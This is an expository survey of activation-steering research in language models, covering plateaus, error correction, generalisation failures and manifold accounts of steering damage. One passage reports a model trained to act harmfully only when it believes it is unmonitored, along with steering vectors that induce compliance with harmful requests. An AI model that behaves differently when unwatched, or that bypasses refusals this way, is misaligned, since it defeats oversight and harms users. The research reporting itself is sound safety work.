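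The network in the proof also differs from a transformer because each layer's output replaces the previous one, so a disturbance that a layer rounds away is gone. A transformer layer can be insensitive to a disturbance without removing it, because the disturbance stays in the shared stream until some layer writes its opposite.

### Activation plateaus

If trained models correct errors, small changes to an ordinary activation should have little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested this in GPT-2 small by rotating an early activation at the last token towards random directions without changing its length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau was absent for artificial activations drawn at random with a realistic mean and covariance.

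Rotating an activation by an angle θ changes its direction as much as adding a perpendicular vector whose length is ρ = tan θ times the activation's. An angle of 40 degrees corresponds to a ρ of 0.84, so a random perturbation almost as long as the activation had little effect.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar behaviour when they moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. For unrelated prompts, the output usually stayed almost constant, changed sharply, and then stayed almost constant again. They call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions. Models with random weights didn't have them, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. The pattern appeared in several model families, but not in Gemma.

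The flatness seems to depend on the activation being realistic. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them. An activation that steering has already made unusual may therefore be more sensitive to a further push, though this experiment did not test steered activations.

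*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. Holding the output of these blocks constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention output constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so they don't depend on normalisation.

Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundaries sharper, much as repeated rounding does. Steering vectors usually enter the stream in the middle of the network, so the fewer remaining layers should dampen them less than they dampened the early perturbations in these experiments.

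### Does the model treat feature directions differently?

A network that was equally robust in every direction would also show plateaus, so plateaus alone don't show that a model corrects errors in its features. Error correction should suppress a disturbance spread across many features more than one concentrated on a single feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026).

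They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, again keeping the length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. For each direction, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the response passed a set threshold. They set the threshold for each pair of directions at half the maximum response of the less responsive one, and took the median response over 30 short pieces of web text. They then rotated towards mixtures of the two directions and fitted the results with the equation

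xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x is the push's component along one direction, divided by the push that would break the plateau along that direction alone, and y is the same ratio for the other direction.

The exponent p describes how the two parts combine. At p = 2, only the total size of the push matters once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account, so splitting it between two directions makes no difference. As p increases, the directions behave more as if each had its own threshold, and a mixture has to be larger to have an effect. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives these results:

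| p | Extra push needed for the mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| No upper limit | up to 41% |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of direction that were candidates for features with three kinds that served as controls. The candidates were differences of means for concepts such as gender, wealth or a programming language; directions from a sparse autoencoder; and directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for the pushes with the largest effect on later layers.

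| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average difference between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The median exponent for the concept directions was 2.30. The most demanding control was the average difference between random pairs of texts, because it is constructed exactly like a difference of means except that the pairs have no concept in common. Its exponent stayed close to 2. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval overlaps those of the controls.

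When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. For concept directions, p also stayed above 2 in five other models, at later layers, and when the researchers added vectors instead of rotating activations, with an average between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation.

The argument for error correction requires p to be greater than 2. At p = 2, the response is a quadratic function of the push. A quadratic function in 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 independent sensitivities, so it can't be more sensitive along each of 100,000 feature directions than along all the directions between them. A higher exponent removes this limit.

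Even so, an exponent of 2.3 makes only a small difference for two directions. A push split evenly between them has to be about 5% larger than a push along one to have the same effect. The difference would grow for pushes spread over many features, reaching about 57% for 1,000 perpendicular and equally sensitive directions if the same rule held.

The true exponent may also be higher, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a toy network that removes noise from its input and whose features they knew exactly. The true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the result for language models. They don't rely much on the exact values, because the network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

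They also offer two other interpretations of the plateaus. Models could learn a general robustness in training that doesn't involve correcting individual features, or the network could be moving slightly unusual activations back towards the region where ordinary ones lie. Neither would change the finding that models treat the candidate directions differently from the controls. In preliminary experiments, however, searching for directions with a high exponent p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

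### From a threshold to a steering window

Plateaus may explain why steering works only within a window of strengths. Below the window, the intended reader doesn't respond and the output hardly changes. Within it, the reader responds and the behaviour appears. Above it, the injection also crosses the thresholds of many other readers and crowds out the prompt, so the text deteriorates. A usable window exists only if the intended reader responds at a much lower strength than the others.

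This explanation is an inference. Some experiments show that plateaus exist and others show that strong steering does damage, but none of them measured a plateau and a steering window with the same vector, layer and model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim came closest. They showed that a 30-degree rotation towards poverty in Gemma 2 9B (a ρ of 0.58) produced stories about people who couldn't afford food, but they didn't report where the story quality began to decline.

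The exponent p also can't explain why a well-chosen vector works so much better than a random one, because calculating p divides out each direction's sensitivity. By one measure of the change in output, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. Most of a good steering vector's advantage probably comes from choosing a sensitive direction.

Behaviour can also seem to have a threshold when the model has none. The log-odds equation that Bigelow and colleagues tested contains no threshold, yet it predicts that weak steering barely changes the probability of a behaviour that starts out very unlikely. The equation fit well at the layers where steering worked best, which is evidence against a large threshold there. Plotting log-odds against α would distinguish the two explanations, because a threshold in the model would produce a flat stretch followed by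 a bend, while the equation predicts a straight line.

Halving α to protect the rest of the model's abilities removes about half of the intended shift if the log-odds change linearly with α, but it could remove nearly all of that shift if the component meant to read the injection has a threshold.

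## Why does a steering vector fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A steering vector tuned on one kind of question can, at the same strength, barely change the behaviour on another kind or even make it rarer. Noise explains only some of these failures. The vector can also carry the wrong signal, or a signal that the model processes differently in the new context.

### Steering is unreliable even on familiar inputs

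Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of steering varies from one question to the next. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and opinions, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour being steered and one that did not. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the non-matching answer from the logit of the matching one at seven values of the steering strength α between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to this difference against α and called its slope steerability. A steerability of 2 means that raising α by 1 raises the logit difference by 2.

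Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, where steering made the behaviour less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain these failures, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions.

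The answer format explains part of the variation. Each question labels its options "A" and "B", and in many datasets the options are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues balanced these labels, so neither should have dominated the vector. But in many datasets, steering still worked much better when the matching answer had one particular label, and that label differed between datasets.

An average can hide such a bias. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour, and also shifts it by 1.5 towards whichever answer is labelled "A". The logit difference then rises by 2.5 when "A" matches the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when "B" does. The average effect is +1, but steering fails on half of the questions. Doubling α makes the failures worse, because the two effects become +5 and −1.

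### New prompts and new models

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts around the questions. In some tests the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and in others the vector came from prompts whose system message contradicted the user's request in the test. Across datasets, the slopes on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors that worked on the original prompts therefore tended to work on the changed ones, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. The correlation doesn't measure this loss, because it would be 1 even if every slope had halved.

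This was a mild test because the questions and answer format stayed the same. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested a larger change by applying vectors for writing traits to summarising and email writing, outside the setting where they were tuned. In both models, vectors for second-person narrative and for text organised under headers transferred poorly, while the trait score for tweet style rose significantly. A new task can therefore strengthen a trait as well as weaken it, though some of the rise in tweet style may come from the task itself, because summaries are already short.

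Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities. It used two methods meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and a task vector is an activation copied from a prompt that contains examples. The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five examples.

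| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model-task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Tuning the layer, the number of heads, and the strength (from 0.5 to 64) helped a great deal, but 48% of the pairs still fell short of 90% at every setting. The real figure is probably higher, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best setting for each pair after seeing the results. They found no architectural difference that explained which models responded. They also suspected that a second stage of pretraining was responsible, but in OLMo, the only model where they could check, it made no significant difference to the internal pattern they were studying.

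Tan and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the slopes in their two models had a rank correlation of 0.77. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since the same opinions may be easy to steer in two chat models even if 36 models differ in how they carry out a word task. But two models are too few to show that the choice of model hardly matters.

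### Four causes of failure

A little algebra helps to separate the possible causes. For a small push, the change in the logit difference is approximately

change ≈ α g(h)·v, with v = s + b + e

g(h) measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each entry of the activation h. The steering vector v has three parts: s is the intended concept, b is a spurious property that came with it, and e is the error from averaging too few examples. A new context can also change the starting activation h or the direction that produces the behaviour.

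| Cause | Do more examples of the same kind help? | Does changing the strength help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Yes | No, because α multiplies the error too |
| Spurious property | No | No |
| Different starting activation | No | Sometimes |
| Concept represented differently | No | No |

Only estimation error is noise in the statistical sense. A vector that encodes a spurious property carries the wrong signal, and so does a vector for a concept that the model represents differently in the new context. As long as the response is roughly linear, increasing the steering strength α makes the effect larger but can't reverse its direction. A negative α would correct the effect on inputs that moved the wrong way, but it would also reverse the effect on inputs that moved the right way.

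Even a correct vector may fail on an unfamiliar input because the model's activation starts further from the behaviour, or on a plateau where small pushes have little effect. This problem is distinct from noise or a wrong signal, and a stronger push can overcome it if the required strength is still inside the steering window.

Besides interfering with the intended effect, unfamiliar data can make weak steering more damaging to the model's other predictions. This happens when the model's probabilities are already wrong in the direction that steering pushes them.

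### How much of the failure is estimation error?

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, contains the measurements needed to estimate this error. For each dataset, it compares the average length of the individual activation differences with the length of their mean, which is the steering vector. The ratio of the first to the second would be about 1 if all the differences pointed the same way, and it rises when they disagree because they partly cancel when averaged. It is near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable.

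If the individual differences have similar lengths and independent errors, the cosine between a vector built from n pairs and the vector from unlimited pairs is approximately

1 / √(1 + (M² − 1)/n)

where M is that ratio. This formula is derived here and does not come from the thesis.

| Pairs of examples | Cosine at M = 2 | Cosine at M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
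| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The thesis measured something close to this by comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, as the formula would predict.

Estimation error can ruin a vector built from ten examples, but it can't explain most of the failures with 250. With 250 examples, the least steerable datasets gave nearly stable vectors, and steering still moved up to half of their answers the wrong way. More examples of the same kind would only have made the estimate of an unhelpful direction more precise.

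Another result in the thesis supports this. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some of which added an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. With some of these prompts, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector in most datasets, but they steered no better than vectors from the original prompts. Braun cautions that every test used the original prompt format, which may have favoured vectors built from it.

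### Is the vector wrong, or has the context changed?

For the same dataset, the seven kinds of prompt gave vectors pointing in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. But their average success was similar, and datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of vector tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that the main obstacle is the behaviour itself, because the model doesn't represent it along one consistent direction.

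Whether steering works seems to depend on the vector as well as the question. Two vectors for the same behaviour often succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types, the results across questions were negatively correlated. Each vector may contain a spurious part that comes from its prompt format. If so, averaging vectors from several formats should cancel some of the spurious parts and reduce the number of shifts in the wrong direction, which would be easy to test.

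To help distinguish a bad vector from an unresponsive context, Tan and colleagues divide the slope of a transferred vector by the slope of a vector made in the new context. If both vectors have little effect there, the context is hard to steer, and this alone does not lower the ratio. A low ratio means that a usable direction exists in the new context but the transferred vector does not match it.

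This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is weak, but it matters because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. The model's starting point alone is unlikely to explain the lower ratio, because each unit of α could still shift the logits by the same amount even if the model starts further from the behaviour and needs a larger total shift. A low ratio therefore suggests that the useful direction has changed or that the vector contains something specific to its original prompt.

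Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a case where the context mattered more than the vector. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer, and steered the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

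When Nguyen and colleagues moved vectors between datasets, the size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset they applied the vector to and very little on the one they made it from. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors made from MMLU and BBH had no useful effect on those datasets but increased mentions of the cue on GPQA, so they must have carried a usable signal. Changing the strength from 2.5 to 7.5 hardly altered the results, so low strength probably wasn't the problem. Four ways of building the vector also gave similar effects, which is further evidence against estimation error.

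*Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a single vector on 48,000 examples to make a model predict numbers from four whole-number inputs. The vector worked on new inputs written the same way but failed on altered ones, including the same kind of numbers spelled out as English words. This failure probably involves a changed representation. With so many examples, estimation error should be tiny, and the numbers and correct answers had not changed, so the vector must have depended on how the model represents digits.

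### Predicting which vectors will work

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* asks whether the training activations can show in advance how well a vector will steer. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Here μ is the difference-of-means vector. Each total variance is the sum of the variances of all the activation entries within one group of examples. A high ratio means the two groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

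In the toy table that introduced difference-of-means vectors, μ is (2, 0, 0), so its squared length is 4. Each group has a total variance of 6.5, which gives an SNR of 4/13, or about 0.31. Most of that variance comes from the middle number, which subtraction removes, so SNR counts some variation as noise even though it never enters the vector. An alternative measure, the average cosine between μ and the individual differences, is unaffected by this variation and equals 0.89 here.

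Across six models and 38 datasets, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76, so a linear fit would account for about 58% of the variation. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The overall correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The average cosine predicted steerability nearly as well.

Braun and colleagues had already found a similar relationship in Llama 2 7B. Steering worked better on datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions, and on datasets whose two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Both properties predicted larger effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction.

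The length of the steering vector may explain part of these correlations. When the individual differences cancel, their mean is short, so the same α changes the activations less. According to Braun's ratios, the vectors for the least steerable datasets were less than half as long, relative to the individual differences, as those for the most steerable. Comparing datasets at equal relative strength ρ would remove the advantage of longer vectors. But length alone can't explain the shifts in the wrong direction, since a shorter vector should weaken an effect without reversing it.

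The SNR study also used artificial activations, built from a known feature and random combinations of others, to test what SNR measures. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true feature, and almost no correlation with the maximum overlap between features. This suggests that SNR predicts success because it reflects how well averaging has recovered the intended direction.

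But the other features in this experiment varied independently of the behaviour. A spurious property that always accompanies the behaviour would separate the two groups just as well and raise the SNR. Braun's instruction prompts may be an example, because the same instruction adds a similar difference to every pair. A high SNR therefore shows that the signal is consistent, but not that it represents the intended behaviour. The study also tested its vectors only on held-out questions from the same datasets, so it doesn't show how well SNR predicts transfer to unfamiliar inputs.

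Features from sparse autoencoders need a different predictor, because their directions don't come from averaging pairs. In *Look Before You Steer*, features with closer neighbours usually needed less strength. The strongest rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The closeness of a feature's neighbours predicts the strength required on one set of prompts, but not whether the effect transfers to others.

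### Why did the study of 50 behaviours find no relationship?

Bas and Novak also tested whether separation predicts steering success across 50 behaviours and found a correlation of −0.045. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a true correlation as strong as 0.7 is unlikely to have produced this result by chance. The difference more likely comes from what they measured.

They didn't divide the separation by the spread within each group. Two behaviours can have the same distance between group averages even if the examples cluster tightly for one and overlap heavily for the other. SNR distinguishes these cases. The paper also describes its measure inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and as a difference between judged trait scores in another.

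The studies also defined success differently. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of written answers, whereas the SNR study and Braun and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's choice between two answers. A trait that the model already shows can score highly even if steering adds little. Averaging over a wide range of strengths could also lower an effective vector's score, because strong steering ruins the text.

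The training prompts may have mattered as well. Bas and Novak used prompts designed to bring out each behaviour or its opposite. If those prompts made the activation differences consistent for nearly all 50 behaviours, as instructions did in Braun's experiments, any measure of consistency would have little variation to explain.

These explanations are compatible, and one reanalysis could test several of them by computing SNR for the 50 behaviours and correlating it with the change from the unsteered trait score at a fixed ρ. If the correlation stayed near zero, the SNR result would probably apply only to multiple-choice questions.

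### Vectors that transfer well

Some vectors transfer well despite coming from very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used gradient descent to find vectors that make a chosen answer more or less likely on one prompt. One experiment used a model trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a prompt where the model behaved well. Adding it caused harmful choices on 93.4% of the test prompts where the model normally behaved well, and subtracting it prevented harmful choices on 83.4% of the prompts where the model normally made them.

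Earlier researchers had also tried to find such a vector using only prompts on which the model behaved well, but they used a difference of means. Their vector caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. Gradient descent may have done better because, unlike a difference of means, it takes the later layers into account and so searches for a direction that those layers respond to.

The choice of training example mattered a great deal, though. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, the best of 24 vectors, each trained on a single example, made the model comply with 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three exceeded 70%. Trying each vector on a few validation prompts may help identify the effective ones.

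*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) used a difference-of-means vector made in simulation to steer a real robot. The robot's model, AwareVLN, follows spoken-style instructions such as "go down the hall", and at each decision it either writes out its reasoning or gives an action directly. In simulation, replacing the usual camera with a lower fisheye camera cut the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. The vector pushed the model's first output token towards reasoning.

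| Strength (α) | Decisions with reasoning, random vector | Decisions with reasoning, steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 100% |

Random vectors did not restore reasoning at any strength. If they were as long as the steering vector, then the steering vector's direction mattered. This result is good evidence that the steering vector still carried the right signal despite a large change in the camera image.

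On the real robot, the unsteered model succeeded in 37.2% of trials. Whenever an operator judged that it had failed, Makowski and colleagues applied the vector at α = 3 and let the model continue. It then succeeded in 59.3% of the failed trials, which raised total success to 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries from 27 failures.

The robot result is weaker evidence about the vector than the simulation result. Steering began only after a failure, so it could raise the success rate but never lower it. The robot experiment also didn't test continuing without steering or with a random vector, so some recoveries might have happened anyway. Still, a model stuck in a loop is unlikely to recover often without some change.

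Another robotics study, *DiMaS* (2026), found that steering models that control robots still had an effect on tasks absent from training. In the hardest transfer to a different set of tasks, the robot moved more slowly with an intervention meant to slow it, but the change was not statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.032).

The number of examples doesn't determine how well a vector transfers, since one prompt was enough in the monitoring experiment and 48,000 examples were not enough in *Beyond Owls*. A more promising explanation is that steering transfers best when it selects between behaviours the model already has. The monitored model could already choose either action, and AwareVLN could already reason, whereas the number-prediction vector had to supply a new calculation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that can already write in the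 second person may still respond poorly to a second-person vector when the task changes to email.

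## Does leaving the usual range of activations explain the damage better than noise does?

Many researchers attribute the damage from strong steering to activations leaving their usual range. In their account, ordinary activations lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. A steering vector pushes activations in a straight line, which soon takes them off this surface. The later layers then decode them badly because they weren't trained on activations like these.

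Both this account and the noise account predict that stronger steering does more damage. They differ on which of two steering vectors of equal length should do more damage.

### Do later layers treat ordinary activations differently?

The surface account requires the network to handle ordinary activations differently from others. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and passed both kinds through blocks of layers. Real activations usually grew moderately longer, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layers, this difference separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

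But activations outside the usual region moved back toward it. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. An activation shrinks only if layers add vectors that point against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

They also found a cluster of separate basins, which are regions that the layers draw nearby activations towards. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into two different basins. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. If this picture is right, steering works by moving the activation out of an ordinary region, and causes damage only when the later layers can't bring it into another one.

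### A formula for the decay

*Why Steering Works* turns the surface account into equations, using two assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles well, activations lie on or near a low-dimensional set. The second is that validity, meaning how reliably the remaining layers decode an activation, falls with distance from that set, and that stronger steering increases the distance on average. The paper models average validity as

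D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / c²]^(−q)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, c sets how far steering can go beyond that point before validity falls much, and q sets how fast it then falls. All three parameters have separate values for positive and negative strengths.

The paper tested the model with questions that each had two reference answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. It calculated preference from the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility, its measure of general competence, from their sum. In the notation used here, the equations are

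log-odds of the target concept = (aα + b) D(α) + constant

log-odds of a useful answer = u D(α) + constant

These equations closely fit steering results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For steering vectors, R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) was at least 0.93 on all three datasets.

The close fit is weak evidence for a surface. The utility equation has eight adjustable numbers and the preference equation has nine, so they can match many smooth curves. The paper also never measures how far an activation lies from the surface, and it estimates α₀, c and q from the same curves they are supposed to explain.

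A harder test used curves fitted on training questions to predict results on new questions from the same datasets. For steering vectors, the utility predictions had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. The preference predictions were less reliable, with R² ranging from −0.14 to 0.99. A negative R² means guessing the average would have been more accurate. The shape of the decline in utility is therefore repeatable, but its cause has not been settled.

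Normalisation can produce the same equations without any surface. Suppose the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, and a reader responds in proportion to the normalised activation. Up to a fixed factor, it receives

(r·h + α r·v) / (‖h‖ √(1 + ρ²))

This is the preference equation with α₀ = 0, q = ½ and c = ‖h‖/‖v‖. For a reader at right angles to v, the α term disappears, leaving the utility equation. We derived this ourselves, and the derivation covers only one normalised reading, whereas a steered activation usually passes through many layers.

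To test how much the surface adds to the explanation, researchers could fix q at ½, set c from measured lengths, and fit the curves again. If the fit stayed about as good, the surface would add little.

*Why Steering Works* also found that slight steering sometimes raised utility, and suggests this may be because the unsteered activation does not lie exactly on the surface. Another possible reason, based on the extended loss formula, is that weak steering improves predictions when it happens to correct an error in the model's probabilities.

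### Steering around the days of the week

Researchers can better test the surface account with concepts whose surface they can measure. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages.

For each task, they took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged those that shared a correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days and months formed loops, while the letters and ages formed open curves.

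They steered from one answer to another in 50 small steps, along the fitted curve or along a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. On straight paths, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up, along each path, the distance between the steered model's output probabilities and those it produces without steering.

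| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because the researchers drew it through the average activation for each answer, so a path from Tuesday to Friday has to pass through Wednesday and Thursday.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They chose a natural sequence of outputs, then searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, months and letters, the R² was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, it was 0.47 against 0.24.

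Signal strength can explain part of the result. If the seven days sat evenly on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre. The weekday signal would be weak there while the rest of the activation kept its strength, so unrelated tokens could become the most likely output. The jumps could also occur without a curved surface. If each day also has its own direction, the midpoint contains half of Tuesday's direction, half of Friday's and none of the directions for the days between.

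These experiments show that steering can produce unnatural outputs without an extreme push, since both ends of every path are averages of ordinary activations. But they measured only the next token, so they provide little evidence about why long answers degrade at high strength. Wurgaft and colleagues leave less orderly concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, to future work.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast from steering a model's predictions between distributions with different means. Steering in a straight line took the predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer.

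However, the advantage of curved paths depends on how researchers construct them. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks with a geometry learned from the model's outputs. Their paths were 12 times more natural for weekdays and 2.4 times more natural for months than those from the better of the straight and fitted-curve methods, but less natural for letters and ages. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because their method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation while the others changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth surface exists.

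### Regions that need different directions

On a curved surface, the direction that strengthens a behaviour can change from place to place. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in Llama 3.2 1B. It grouped the activations from non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. Many of these vectors pointed well away from the overall difference of means.

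Curveball steering maps activations into a space where a curved path becomes straight, steers them there, and maps the result back. The push can therefore differ in direction and size between activations. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of choosing the target answer, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight |
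|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 93.4 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |
| Power-seeking | 14.9 | 2.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 15 |
| Self-awareness | 25.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |

Results for written answers were mixed. On Llama, straight steering raised the judge's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, and Curveball raised it by 26.1. On Phi, straight steering raised it by 61 points and Curveball by 100.

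These results help explain why one vector can move some answers the wrong way. They do much less to explain why text breaks down, because the main comparison measured how strongly each method produced the behaviour, not how much it damaged the text.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations into short codes, then divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between codes. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat space, but the two distances, as the paper defines them, can be on different scales. If an autoencoder halved every distance in a flat space, every ratio would be 2.

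### Can moving the activation back repair the text?

If leaving the surface causes the damage, moving a steered activation back should repair some of it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. After steering, they mixed the activation with an equal proportion of random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result is more like an ordinary activation but keeps much of the steered concept.

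The repair worked for sentiment, personas, and features from a sparse autoencoder. Repaired text generally showed more of the intended concept than plainly steered text of equal fluency. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards an evil persona, plain steering at α = 2 and repaired steering at α = 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. Text with that score is still poor, so the repair raised the strength at which the damage appeared but did not remove it.

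The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. It also grew as Luo and colleagues used more computation to train the diffusion model. The surface account predicts this growth, since a better model of ordinary activations should be better at restoring them.

The repair probably removes some of the steering vector, but weaker steering can't fully explain the improvement. Luo and colleagues compared the methods across a range of strengths, and reducing α alone did not give the same combination of concept and fluency. The repair also does some damage itself, since applying it to unsteered activations raised Llama 8B's prediction loss by 0.05.

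But the repair test supports both accounts, because a network trained to remove noise may also remove interference. If steering makes a hundred absent features look slightly active, a denoiser that has learned which features usually occur together would suppress the absent ones. It could also reduce an exaggerated concept to a plausible level, which would restore some of the prompt's share of the activation.

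### Where the predictions differ

The table compares a simple version of each account. In one, damage depends only on distance from the surface, and in the other, it depends on interference and on how much of the prompt survives.

| Test | Prediction from distance | Prediction from noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | As much damage, or more | Less, if the steering vector overlaps more with readers | Unclear |
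| Adding or subtracting a trait | Less damage towards ordinary activations | Equal, if the vector is at right angles to the activation | Adding does more damage |
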